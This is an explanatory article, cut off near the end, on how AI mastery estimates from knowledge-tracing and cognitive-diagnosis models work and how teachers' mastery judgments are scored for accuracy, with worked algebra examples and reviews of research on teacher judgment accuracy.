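# How AI Estimates of Student Mastery Affect Teachers' Judgments

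## What is a mastery judgment, and what does an AI system tell the teacher?

A mastery judgment is a teacher's estimate of whether a student has learned a particular skill well enough to use it reliably, often given as a number from 0 to 1. Teachers make these judgments constantly. Many tutoring systems and testing platforms compute the same kind of number, called a mastery estimate, from the student's answers, and some show it to the teacher. Only a few controlled experiments have studied how seeing this estimate affects the teacher's own judgment.

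Suppose an algebra teacher wants to know how well a student can factor quadratic expressions. The student has answered three questions. Asked to factor x² + 7x + 12, the student correctly wrote (x + 3)(x + 4). Asked to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0, the student answered −2 and −3, but the solutions are 2 and 3. The last question was multiple choice, and the student picked the correct simplified form of (x² − 9)/(x + 3) from four options.

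A score of two out of three does not show how well the student can factor. The student may have picked the right fraction by luck. The wrong solutions are harder to interpret, because two different mistakes can lead to −2 and −3. The student may have factored x² − 5x + 6 incorrectly as (x + 2)(x + 3), or factored it correctly and then lost the signs in the last step. Only the first mistake calls for more work on factoring.

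Neither a teacher nor a program can observe mastery directly, so both must infer it from performance. A student who has not mastered a skill may still answer correctly, and a student who has mastered it may answer wrongly. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for fitting mastery models, uses the standard names for these errors, guess and slip. In *Neural Cognitive Diagnosis for Intelligent Education Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that they cannot obtain a student's true proficiency, so they test their model indirectly, by how well it predicts answers. Anyone scoring a teacher's judgment has the same problem, because there is no true value to compare it with.

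Experienced teachers look at more than whether answers are right. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, asked seven Chinese secondary-school teachers how they would judge an unknown student's mastery from a test paper. All seven mentioned how difficult the questions were as well as whether the answers were correct. Six looked for typical error patterns, and six asked whether the questions went beyond what the class was supposed to have learned. One teacher did say that in practice the judgment depends mostly on the correctness rate.

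Whether a student gets more practice, moves on to the next topic, or gets extra help depends on the mastery judgment. Errors in either direction can harm students. *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that needless practice can take up as much as 58% of all practice in a badly tuned system, while students who move on too early may end up frustrated or bored. Some systems make the decision automatically. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes a tutor for beginning programmers that kept setting extra exercises until its mastery estimate for every rule in a section reached 0.95. The 25 students did an average of 23 extra exercises (range 1 to 49) on top of 40 compulsory ones.

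### Knowledge components and the Q-matrix

Before any program can estimate mastery of factoring, somebody has to decide which questions test it. Researchers call a skill or concept that a question requires a knowledge component. They record the links in a table, the Q-matrix, with a row for each question, a column for each knowledge component, and a 1 wherever the question requires the component. For the algebra student it might look like this:

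| Question | Factoring quadratics | Solving from factors | Cancelling in fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor x² + 7x + 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Simplify (x² − 9)/(x + 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The wrong solutions in the table are ambiguous because solving the equation takes two skills, and the error could lie in either. Questions that require more than one skill are common. In the high-school examination data that Wang and colleagues used, a question required 1.53 knowledge components on average.

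Experts usually fill in the Q-matrix by hand, and they make mistakes. Wang and colleagues give the example of an equation-solving exercise labeled only "Equation" though it also requires division. A student who cannot divide will then appear unable to handle equations. A teacher might notice the problem by reading the question, but could not notice it from the finished estimate alone.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing, with numbers

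Knowledge tracing is the family of models that update an estimate of what a student knows after each answer. The classic version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, goes back to Corbett and Anderson's tutor. It treats each skill as either learned or unlearned, with nothing in between, and in its standard form it leaves out forgetting. Four numbers drive it, and researchers usually fit them to the records of earlier students. The values here are for illustration:

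- the prior, the probability that the student had already mastered the skill before the first question: 0.40
- the slip probability: 0.10
- the guess probability: 0.20
- the learning rate, the probability that a student who has not mastered the skill learns it while working on a question: 0.15

Suppose the algebra student's first answer, the correct factoring of x² + 7x + 12, comes in. Imagine 100 students with the same prior. Forty have mastered factoring, and 36 of them answer correctly, because one in ten slips. Sixty have not, and 12 of them guess correctly. That makes 48 correct answers, 36 of them from students with mastery, so the probability of mastery given a correct answer is 36/48, or 0.75. Call this number q. The student may also have learned something from the question, so a second step adds the learning rate for the share of cases where mastery was still missing:

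new estimate = q + (1 − q) × learning rate = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.79

Next comes the wrong answer to the equation. A student with mastery gives a wrong answer with probability 0.10, and a student without it with probability 0.80, which is 1 minus the guess probability. So

q = (0.79 × 0.10) / (0.79 × 0.10 + 0.21 × 0.80) = 0.32

and the learning step brings the estimate to 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.15 = 0.42. One wrong answer has wiped out nearly everything that the right answer added. The correct choice on the fraction question then lifts the estimate back to 0.80.

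The estimate depends on the order of the student's answers. If the student had answered the first question wrong and the second right, the estimate after two questions would be 0.62 instead of 0.42, because a student can learn along the way and recent answers are better evidence of what the student knows now. A plain percentage of correct answers ignores order. Zhang and colleagues point out that a student who alternates between right and wrong over six questions scores the same 50% as a student who gets three wrong and then three right, although mastery is more plausible for the second student.

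The mastery estimate also differs from the chance of a correct answer. At an estimate of 0.42, the student will answer the next question correctly with probability 0.42 × 0.90 + 0.58 × 0.20, or 0.49, because a student who hasn't mastered the skill can still guess correctly. The gap is wider for a weak student. At an estimate of 0.05, the chance of a correct answer is 0.235.

When mastery is judged by a cut-off, a small accident can add a lot of work. With these parameters, two correct answers in a row carry the estimate past 0.95, the threshold in Corbett and Anderson's tutor and still a common one. A student who mistypes the second answer needs two more correct answers to pass it, so the typo raises the total from two questions to four. A wrong answer matters less when the record is longer. After two correct answers it lowers the estimate from 0.95 to 0.76, but after only one it lowers the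 estimate to 0.42.

The most important point for the teacher's role is that the calculation uses only the marks it receives. Suppose the student's written working shows that they factored x² − 5x + 6 correctly and only got the signs wrong afterwards. That answer shows success at factoring. If the teacher recorded it as correct, the same formula would give 0.99 after the three questions instead of 0.80. A program that could read the working could make the same correction, but the standard model uses only whether each answer was marked right or wrong.

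Bayesian knowledge tracing is still used, although newer models predict students' answers better. Zhang and colleagues say this is because people can interpret it and teachers can use its straightforward estimates. They studied Rori, a mathematics tutor that uses Bayesian knowledge tracing and is available to students in several African countries through WhatsApp.

### Models that work differently

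**Performance factors analysis** replaces the hidden state with counts of the student's past successes and failures. Pavlik, Cen and Koedinger (2009), in *Performance Factors Analysis*, proposed it partly because researchers had not used knowledge tracing for actions that need several skills at once. For each skill, the model takes a starting value, adds one weight for every past success and another for every past failure, and sums the results over all the skills the question requires. A logistic function then turns the sum into the probability of a correct answer. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania's *Knowledge Inference* give an example with a starting value of −0.5, a success weight of 0.2 and a failure weight of 0.1. The probability starts at 0.38, rises to 0.40 and 0.43 after two wrong answers, and reaches 0.48 after a right one. Wrong answers raise the probability here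 because the student practises even while failing. With a failure weight of −0.5, the same two wrong answers would lower it to 0.18. The model uses only the counts, so a right answer followed by a wrong one gives the same probability as a wrong answer followed by a right one.

Sources differ on whether this amounts to an explicit mastery figure. *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen, 2025) treats each skill's sum as an explicit estimate of ability, while the University of Pennsylvania slides state that the model has no direct expression of latent skill apart from the probability of a correct answer. Both describe the same equation. It produces a number for each skill on an unbounded scale, and converting that number to a value between 0 and 1 gives the probability of a correct answer, including lucky guesses. A teacher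 who reads that value as mastery is therefore slightly misinterpreting it.

**Deep knowledge tracing** uses a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state forward from one answer to the next. According to *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021), the input is the skill label of each question and whether the student got it right, and the output is a list of probabilities of answering each type of question correctly. The internal state is a string of numbers with no intuitive meaning, so there is no explicit mastery figure to show a teacher. In *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing*, Scruggs, Baker and McLaren (2019) used a simple method to produce one. They averaged the predicted probabilities over all the questions a student had attempted for a given skill, and suggested that a system could show these averages to students and teachers as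 skill bars. Because the average covers the whole period of practice, including early struggles, it is not quite an estimate of what the student can do now.

The network's predictions also sometimes fall after a correct answer, as Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, and a teacher would find this baffling. This cannot happen in the Bayesian model with the numbers above. Scruggs and colleagues used a version of the network that its developers had extended to remove such reversals, so the defect lies more in the original design than in the whole approach.

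**The neural cognitive diagnosis model** (NeuralCD), developed by Wang and colleagues, comes from a different tradition, cognitive diagnosis. Cognitive diagnosis models infer mastery of several knowledge components from a set of answers, typically a test, and usually assume that the student's knowledge stays fixed while they answer. NeuralCD gives each student a proficiency between 0 and 1 for every component. For each question, the model looks up the required components in the Q-matrix, subtracts each component's difficulty from the student's proficiency, and scales the differences by how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. A neural network uses the result to predict the probability of a correct answer, and training adjusts the proficiencies until the predictions fit the students' actual answers.

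NeuralCD's proficiencies are readable because Wang and colleagues restricted the network so that higher proficiency on a component never lowers the chance of a correct answer. When they removed this restriction, the students' ranking on a component agreed much less well with their actual answers. NeuralCD therefore provides an explicit figure for each component. However, it does not model students' learning, so it suits an examination better than a week of practice.

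A mastery estimate of 0.60 means different things in Bayesian knowledge tracing and NeuralCD. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, it is the probability that the student has the skill, assuming that a student either has it or does not. In NeuralCD, it is a position on a scale of proficiency. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a student with a proficiency of 0.60 in ordering fractions gives the right answer to a question of difficulty 0.35. A dashboard could show "60%" in both cases. A teacher who thinks of mastery as a matter of degree will find the NeuralCD meaning natural, but may misread the Bayesian number as "knows a bit more than half of it".

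A teacher can also paste a student's answers into a general-purpose chatbot and ask it to estimate mastery. Hooshyar and colleagues object that language models on their own keep no explicit record of what each learner knows over time. They cite a 2025 comparison in which an open-source language model gave unstable mastery estimates even after extra training and did worse than deep knowledge tracing. A result from one open-source model in 2025 is weak evidence about the much stronger systems of late 2026. The missing record is a matter of design, though, and Hooshyar and colleagues recommend pairing the language model with a dedicated model of the learner to provide it.

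### What the teacher sees

A model's output can reach the teacher bare, with a good deal of context, or not at all. Experiments on teachers' judgments compare several levels of support. For the algebra student they would look roughly like this, with each level adding to the one above (the class figure is invented):

| Level of support | What the teacher sees |
|---|---|
| Raw answers only | The three questions and the student's answers |
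| Statistics | How hard each question was and how the class did, for instance that 45% solved the equation |
| Mastery estimate | "Factoring quadratics: 0.80" |
| Estimate with its reasoning | Which answers moved the figure, and that it would be 0.99 if the student had solved the equation |

Interviews with teachers partly support going as far as the last row. Wei and colleagues interviewed seven teachers. All seven wanted to know why a system had reached its result, and six said they would challenge a result that conflicted with their own view. Wei and colleagues then built XIA, a platform that runs on NeuralCD and offers two kinds of explanation. A contrastive explanation changes the student's answers and recomputes the estimate. In their example, a student who answers the first question right and the next two wrong has an estimate of 40%. If the student had instead answered only the second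 question right, the estimate would be 34%, which shows that the first question carries more weight. A counterfactual explanation starts from a different estimate and shows the answers that a student at that level would most likely have given. For example, if the model estimates 52% but the teacher believes 34%, XIA shows that a student at 34% would most likely have answered all three questions wrong.

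Real experiments often give teachers several kinds of information at once. Wei and colleagues divided 21 pre-service teachers (student teachers without a full teaching post) into three groups. One had no tool, the second had the statistics screens, and the third had those screens plus the diagnosis and its explanations. The statistics screens also compared mastery across topics, so the second group saw some mastery figures without the reasoning behind them. If that group does better than the one with no tool, it is hard to say whether the statistics or the mastery figures made the difference.

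Khalid and colleagues varied the model behind the information shown to 12 university-level teachers. The teachers always saw a simulated student's past successes and failures and the predicted chance of success on each task. They also saw a graph of estimated ability when the model was Bayesian knowledge tracing or performance factors analysis, but not when it was deep knowledge tracing, which had no such estimate. The teachers chose tasks and decided when to stop teaching, so the experiment bears on teaching decisions and only indirectly on mastery judgments.

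Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, as when the algebra teacher adopts the 0.80 even though the student's working shows three correct factorings. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when a teacher dismisses an accurate low estimate because the student seems confident in class.

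## How is the accuracy of a mastery judgment measured?

Advice can be wrong only if there is a right answer to compare it with. Researchers call the value they treat as the right answer the reference standard, and the error of a judgment is its distance from that value. Nobody can observe mastery, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with that difficulty set aside at first. Imagine that somebody knows how far five students have mastered factoring quadratics, and that two teachers judge them:

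| Student | Reference standard | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Bea | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Carlos | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Dina | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Emma | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

### MAE and RMSE

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between judgment and reference standard. Root mean square error (RMSE) squares each gap, averages the squares and takes the square root. With J for a judgment, R for the reference standard and n for the number of students:

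MAE = (|J₁ − R₁| + … + |Jₙ − Rₙ|) / n

RMSE = √[((J₁ − R₁)² + … + (Jₙ − Rₙ)²) / n]

Teacher A is off by 0.10 on every student, so the MAE and RMSE are both 0.10. Teacher B is off by 0.02 on four students and by 0.42 on Emma. The MAE is (4 × 0.02 + 0.42) / 5, which is also 0.10, but the RMSE is √[(4 × 0.0004 + 0.1764) / 5], or 0.19.

RMSE is never smaller than MAE, and the difference grows as the gaps become more uneven. RMSE² − MAE² equals the variance of the gap sizes. For Teacher B, that is 0.0356 − 0.0100 = 0.0256, a standard deviation of 0.16. With both figures, a reader can tell whether a teacher makes small errors about every student or large errors about a few.

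The best measure depends on whom the errors affect. A teacher planning one lesson for the whole class would be better off with B's judgments, since four of the five are almost exact, while A's make the whole class look readier than it is. Emma, however, would be better off with Teacher A. RMSE is more useful to a school that uses these judgments to pick students for remedial lessons, because one large error can put a student in the wrong group. MAE suits cases where the harm grows in proportion to the error, as hours of needless practice might.

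Statisticians have argued for two centuries about whether to use RMSE or MAE. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, a review for earth scientists, concludes that neither is inherently better. RMSE is optimal when errors follow a bell curve, and MAE when they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values. MAE is also less sensitive to outliers. That is an advantage when an outlier is a faulty reading, but in a class an outlier is a student whose mastery was badly misjudged.

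When the reference standard is a yes or a no, such as whether the student answers the next question correctly, an exaggerated forecast can have a lower MAE than an accurate one. Pelánek's *Metrics for Evaluation of Student Models* gives the example of a simulated student who answers correctly with probability 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 is exactly right, and its expected absolute error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A forecast of 0.9 is too high, yet its expected absolute error is only 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, and a forecast of 1.0 lowers it further, to 0.30. Squared error ranks the forecasts correctly, with an expected value of 0.21 for the forecast of 0.7 and 0.25 for the forecast of 0.9.

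Pelánek concludes that researchers should not use MAE for yes-or-no outcomes. When Pelánek compared 15 models on each of 20 simulated datasets, the same model scored best on both MAE and RMSE for only 3 datasets. The objection to MAE is weaker when the reference standard is a graded value like Carlos's 0.60.

### Rank order, level and spread

Research on teachers' judgments has mostly measured accuracy by correlation, partly because of the kind of judgment researchers collect. Hoge and Coladarci (1989) distinguish indirect from direct comparisons. In an indirect comparison, the teacher rates a student's achievement, say from poor to excellent, and researchers compare the rating with a test score. Because the rating and the score are on different scales, researchers can't subtract one from the other, but they can check whether students with better ratings score higher. In a direct comparison,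 the teacher predicts the test score itself, so researchers can measure how far the prediction is from the actual score.

Direct comparisons allow researchers to calculate several components of accuracy:

- **Rank order** is the correlation between judgments and results within a class. It is 1 when the judgments rise in step with the results and 0 when the two are unrelated.
- **Level** is the average judgment minus the average result. It is positive when the teacher rates the class too high.
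- **Spread**, also called differentiation, is the standard deviation of the judgments divided by that of the results. Below 1, the teacher makes the students look more alike than they are.

On these measures the two teachers look quite different:

| Measure | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| RMSE | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Level | +0.10 | −0.08 |
| Spread | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.56 |

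Real teachers show the same unevenness. Karing, Rausch and Artelt (2024), in *Teacher Judgement Accuracy*, describe a study in which 64 teachers of German predicted which of seven multiple-choice reading questions each of seven students would get right. On average, the level was 0.08 too high and the spread was 0.94, which is close to perfect, but the correlation was only 0.20. Teachers' accuracy on one component only weakly predicted their accuracy on the others, with correlations between components ranging from −0.06 to 0.31.

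The same teachers had a hit rate of 0.66, meaning that 66% of their predictions about single answers were correct. This figure needs to be compared with a baseline, even though it looks far better than a correlation of 0.20. If students get 70% of the questions right, a teacher who predicts success every time has a hit rate of 0.70 without knowing anything about the students.

Level, spread and correlation fit together in one equation. The mean squared error, which is the square of RMSE, always splits as follows:

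mean squared error = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 × SD of judgments × SD of reference values × (1 − correlation)

The derivation takes two steps. The average of any squared quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance. Applied to the errors J − R, this gives the squared difference in means plus the variance of the errors. With s for a standard deviation and r for the correlation, the variance of a difference is s_J² + s_R² − 2·r·s_J·s_R, and this rearranges to (s_J − s_R)² + 2·s_J·s_R·(1 − r). The equation holds for any set of predictions, as Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, a paper on training neural networks. For the two teachers it gives:

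- Teacher A: 0.0100 + 0 + 0 = 0.0100
- Teacher B: 0.0071 + 0.0032 + 0.0253 = 0.0356

Teacher A ranks the students perfectly but misjudges every student's mastery. Adding a constant to all the judgments, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the correlation. A teacher who halved every true value would still have a correlation of 1, but an MAE of 0.30.

The split also shows what kind of help would work. If Teacher A learned that the class average is 0.60, they could remove the whole error by subtracting 0.10 from every judgment. Teacher B might respond to the same information by raising every judgment by 0.084. B's RMSE would then fall from 0.19 to 0.17, but the MAE would rise from 0.10 to 0.13, because four good judgments would get worse while Emma's improved. Researchers could therefore conclude that the class average helped or harmed Teacher B's accuracy, depending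 on which measure they used.

Yan and colleagues observe that as a neural network trains, its squared error keeps falling because the mean and spread of its predictions improve, while the correlation stops improving. If teachers' RMSE falls when they see AI estimates, they may likewise have corrected only the mean and spread of their judgments, and be no better at telling which student needs help.

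Under this equation, squared error is lowest when the spread ratio equals the correlation, provided the correlation is positive. Researchers count a ratio of 1 as perfect, but it minimises squared error only when the correlation is also 1. Suppose a teacher judges the average level correctly and has a correlation of 0.5, in a class where the true standard deviation is 0.20. The RMSE is 0.20 if the teacher's judgments are as spread out as true mastery, and 0.17 if they are half as spread out. A teacher who is unsure of the ranking is therefore more accurate when keeping judgments close to the average, even though this looks like a failure to differentiate between students.

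Accuracy figures for a single teacher are unreliable because they are often based on one class or a handful of students. *A more comprehensive, more reliable multilevel approach* (Lohmann, Machts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical model that estimates all three components together. In simulations, the model gave more accurate figures for individual teachers than the usual method of calculating each component separately, although in some conditions the improvement was small.

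### Direction, groups and cut-offs

MAE and RMSE both discard the sign of an error, but overestimating a student can have different effects from underestimating one. Kaufmann's *Teachers' judgment accuracy* links overestimation to work that is too hard and to weaker self-concept and motivation, and underestimation to boredom and underperformance.

The level component shows whether a teacher's judgments are too high or too low, but only for the class as a whole. If Teacher C rates the better-off half of a class 0.10 too high and the poorer half 0.10 too low, C's MAE and RMSE are both 0.10, the same as Teacher A's, and the level component is zero. The bias appears only in errors calculated separately for each group. Karing and colleagues report a similar pattern among German primary teachers, who judged students from the upper half of the social scale more favourably, relative to their test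 results, than students from the lower half. In the same research project, secondary teachers' judgments of reading showed no such difference.

The averaging method can also hide large errors about some students. Pelánek's *Measuring Predictive Performance of User Models* shows that error measures for models depend on whether researchers pool all predictions or average within skills or students first. The same applies to measures of teachers' judgments. If a teacher judges ten skills of one student with a gap of 0.05 each, and two skills of another with a gap of 0.35 each, the pooled MAE is 0.10. Averaging within each student first gives 0.20. The pooled figure is lower because it gives more weight to the student whom the teacher judged on more skills.

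A cut-off for mastery changes the comparison again, because a judgment then only has to fall on the correct side of it. Pelánek points out that a threshold of 0.5 treats 0.49 and 0.51 as different but 0.51 and 0.99 as the same. If the school sets the cut-off at 0.75, only Emma has reached mastery by the reference standard. Teacher A also passes Dina, at 0.80, so an error of 0.10 sends her on too early. Teacher B fails Emma, who then has to practise what she already knows. Each teacher makes one wrong decision. If the cut-off is 0.95, as in Corbett and Anderson's tutor, nobody has reached mastery. Teacher A now wrongly passes Emma, while Teacher B gets every decision right despite underestimating Emma by 0.42.

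Errors near the cut-off are worth counting separately because small differences in average accuracy can matter a good deal there. Pelánek cites an analysis of real student data in which switching between slightly different models changed the amount of needless or missing practice by 7 to 20%.

### Choosing a reference standard

In real studies, researchers don't have a column of true values like the one for Amir and his classmates. They have to use a substitute, and every substitute has its own faults.

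**A later test** has the advantage of using answers that neither the teacher nor the model had when estimating mastery, but mastery can change before the test. A teacher who correctly judges Bea's mastery at 0.50 may give her extra practice, and two weeks later she may get everything right. The teacher's accurate judgment would then look like a serious underestimate because the teacher acted on it. Giving the test sooner after the judgment reduces this problem.

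**A longer test** reduces the effect of luck on scores. If students get 70% of factoring questions right in the long run, their scores on a ten-question test will scatter around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.14. A teacher who estimated exactly 0.70 for each of them would be right about their long-run performance but still have an RMSE of 0.14. With 25 questions the RMSE drops to 0.09, and with 100 questions to 0.05. Short tests can also lower correlations. Karing and colleagues suspect that their seven questions did this because they did not separate the students well. Kaufmann finds that earlier reviews underestimated teachers' accuracy, partly because they did not correct for measurement error.

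Guesses and slips affect the share of correct answers even on a very long test. With the probabilities from the knowledge-tracing example (0.20 for a guess and 0.10 for a slip), students without the skill would score about 0.20 on such a test, and students with it about 0.90. A teacher who put the probability of mastery at 0 for the first group and 1 for the second would be exactly right about mastery, but would miss the test scores by about 0.20 and 0.10.

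A tutoring system's own decisions can also distort a long record of student answers. Pelánek describes a tutor that mistakenly treats two skills as one. After students answer questions on the first skill correctly, the tutor marks the combined skill as mastered and moves on, so the record contains very few of the questions on the second skill that would have exposed the mistake.

**A consensus of experts** can reflect the student's written working, which a score leaves out. Averaging the experts' judgments reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. If each expert's error is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.15, the error of a five-expert average has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Urhahne and Wijnia (2021), in *A review on the accuracy of teacher judgments*, show that teachers tend to overestimate achievement on standardized tests. A panel of experienced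 teachers may well do the same, which would make a teacher who overestimates every student look accurate.

**A simulated student** is the only kind whose mastery the researcher knows for certain, because the researcher sets it. A program then generates the student's answers. Pelánek cites several studies that examine models this way, most of them using Bayesian knowledge tracing. The generated answers follow the program's assumptions, so an advising model with the same assumptions has an advantage it would lack in a classroom. If the program produces only right and wrong marks, teachers also can't use part of their expertise, because they can't see errors such as a lost minus sign.

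Even when researchers know a simulated student's true state, a teacher judging from the student's answers can't expect an error of zero. Suppose the answers make mastery 80% likely. The best possible judgment is then 0.80, but the true state is either 1 or 0. The expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, which corresponds to an RMSE of 0.40. It is fair to compare the teacher's RMSE with 0.40, because no judgment based on the answers could have a lower expected error.

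Teachers' judgments can be compared with **a model's own estimate**, calculated from many more answers than the teacher sees. This estimate is attractive because it is easy to obtain and already on the scale from 0 to 1. Wei and colleagues scored pre-service teachers against estimates from NeuralCD, the model that also drives their tool.

### Scoring teachers against the model that advises them

When the same model gives the advice and supplies the reference standard, agreement with the model can be mistaken for accuracy. Suppose a student's true mastery of factoring is 0.50 and the teacher first judges it to be 0.55. The model estimates 0.75 because the Q-matrix wrongly labels some easy multiplication questions as factoring. The reference standard, which the model computes from a longer record with the same wrong labels, is also 0.75. After seeing the model's estimate, the teacher moves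 halfway toward it, to 0.65. The teacher's error falls from 0.20 to 0.10 when measured against the reference standard, but rises from 0.05 to 0.15 when measured against the student's true mastery.

This follows from simple algebra. If a teacher moves a share w of the way from their own judgment to the advice, and the advice equals the reference standard, then

measured error afterwards = (1 − w) × measured error before

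The formula does not include the student's true mastery, so a drop in MAE shows only how far teachers followed the model's advice, not whether their judgments became more accurate. Teachers who always move halfway toward the model's estimate will halve their MAE, even if the model drew its estimates at random.

In practice, the advice and the reference standard seldom match exactly. If the advice is based on three answers and the reference standard on twenty-five, a lucky guess among the three will distort the advice much more than the reference standard, and a teacher who follows the advice will rightly score lower on accuracy. But errors built into the model, such as wrong labels in the Q-matrix or a false assumption about learning, skew both estimates in the same direction, however long the record. A teacher who reads the student's working, recognises a sign error and overrules the model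 may then be right about the student and still get a worse score.

A control group does not solve this problem, because only the teachers with the tool see numbers that resemble the answer key. Their apparent advantage over the control group may partly or wholly reflect agreement with the tool rather than better judgment. A better safeguard is to score both groups' judgments against students' answers to questions the advising model never used, with skill labels from people who had no part in its Q-matrix.

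## How accurate are teachers and mastery models on their own?

Without software, teachers judge students' overall achievement moderately well, but there is much less evidence that they can judge a single skill. The better mastery models predict a student's next answer more accurately than a simple average does, but they are less reliable at predicting how the student will do on a later test. Researchers have mostly tested teachers and models on different students and tasks, so it is still unclear which estimates mastery more accurately.

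### Teachers' judgments of achievement

Hoge and Coladarci's 1989 review of 16 studies found an average correlation of 0.65 between teachers' judgments and test scores. *Accuracy of teachers' judgments of students' academic achievement* (Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller, 2012) pooled 75 later studies and found a mean correlation of 0.63 and a median of 0.53. Teachers were more accurate when they knew which test their judgments would be compared with, and when researchers asked for something specific, such as the number of questions a student would get right, instead of a general rating.

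Kaufmann pooled 122 studies covering almost 86,000 students, giving larger studies more weight, and found an average correlation of 0.58 between teachers' judgments and students' test scores. Random errors in the tests and judgments lower this correlation. The usual correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Reliability averaged 0.86 for the tests and 0.89 for the judgments, so the corrected correlation is roughly 0.58 / √(0.86 × 0.89) = 0.66. Kaufmann calculated 0.65 with a fuller method and concluded that earlier reviews underestimated teachers' accuracy.

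The corrected figure is only slightly higher than the uncorrected 0.63 from 2012 because those 75 studies average 0.56 under Kaufmann's weighting before any correction. Part of the correction removes the effect of inconsistency in teachers' ratings, which is too generous for practical purposes. A school has to work with the rating it gets, even if the teacher would rate the same student differently next week. With only the tests' errors removed, Kaufmann's figure is 0.62.

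Results also vary widely between studies. Kaufmann estimates that 80% of studies would have a corrected correlation between 0.48 and 0.81, and random error explains only about a tenth of the variation. The averages for mathematics (0.59) and language (0.60) are nearly the same.

### What this means for one student

Suppose that teachers' judgments and students' achievement both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.65. Among students whom the teacher places exactly in the middle of the class, the standard deviation of achievement is √(1 − 0.65²), or about 0.76, times that of the whole class. About two thirds of these students lie between the 22nd and 78th percentiles of achievement.

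The same correlation means that, of two students picked at random, the one the teacher rates higher is actually ahead about 73% of the time. If a teacher with 28 students picks the seven who seem weakest for extra lessons, only about four will actually be among the weakest seven.

A single skill is harder to judge than general achievement. Suppose half the variation in students' mastery of factoring comes from their general ability in algebra and half is specific to factoring. If a teacher knew every student's general ability perfectly, but nothing else, their judgments would have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with students' mastery of factoring. But the teacher could not tell which skill a given student was weakest in, and they need to know that to choose the student's next exercise.

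Some evidence suggests that teachers rely on a general impression. *Teachers' judgment accuracy concerning consistent and inconsistent student profiles* (Südkamp, Praetorius and Spinath, 2018) compared 43 teachers' judgments of students' cognitive abilities, self-concept, motivation and anxiety with test scores and self-reports from 743 students. The students' data produced two consistent profiles and one inconsistent one, but the teachers' judgments produced only consistent profiles. These are broad traits, so the result is only indirect evidence about skills such as factoring and cancelling fractions. The German teachers' correlation of 0.20 on single reading questions also suggests that finer judgments are harder, although that test was very short.

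It is less clear which students teachers misjudge most. Südkamp and her colleagues expected teachers to judge students with consistent profiles more accurately, but did not find this. Kaufmann found no difference in accuracy between studies with few girls and studies with many. An earlier reanalysis of Hoge and Coladarci's studies found no evidence that accuracy was related to learning disabilities or grade level. However, a correlation can miss bias against a group.

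### Which cues teachers use

A teacher's accuracy depends on which pieces of information, or cues, they rely on. A student's work on similar tasks is usually the best predictor of how the student will do on the next one. Behaviour in class, interest, family background and general ability predict it less well. Teachers use both kinds of cue, especially when they know the student. Working out what a student can do from a page of answers takes more effort than recalling an impression of the student.

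Using more cues can make a judgment worse. Suppose students' practice scores correlate 0.70 with a later test, their confidence in class correlates 0.10 with it, and the two cues are uncorrelated with each other. A teacher's judgments would correlate 0.70 with the test if they were based only on practice scores, but (0.70 + 0.10) / √2, or 0.57, if they gave both cues equal weight.

In the simplest form of the lens model, a teacher's accuracy is the product of three numbers: how well the available cues predict the test, how closely the teacher's weighting of the cues matches the best one, and how consistently the teacher applies that weighting. For example, values of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85 give an accuracy of 0.61. Kaufmann considers how well teachers weight the cues a key factor in accuracy and suggests training them to interpret cues better. A mastery model is perfectly consistent, since the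 same answers always give the same estimate, but it can still use poor cues or weight them badly.

### How well models predict the next answer

Researchers usually test how well mastery models predict whether a student's next answer will be right. A common measure, AUC, is the probability that a model gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) compared six models on four public datasets. Deep knowledge tracing scored between 0.63 and 0.77, and Bayesian knowledge tracing between 0.51 and 0.57.

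No type of mastery model is the most accurate on every dataset. *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet, Koedinger and colleagues, 2020) found that logistic regression, the family that includes performance factors analysis, was the most accurate on four of nine datasets, and deep knowledge tracing was the most accurate on the other five.

An audit from November 2026 suggests that such rankings depend partly on the data each model receives. *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History* (Saputra, 2026) used data from ASSISTments, an American platform for mathematics practice. In the usual comparison, a recurrent network receives a student's answers on all skills in order, while performance factors analysis receives only counts for the skill in question. The network had the lower Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities),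 at 0.180 against 0.198.

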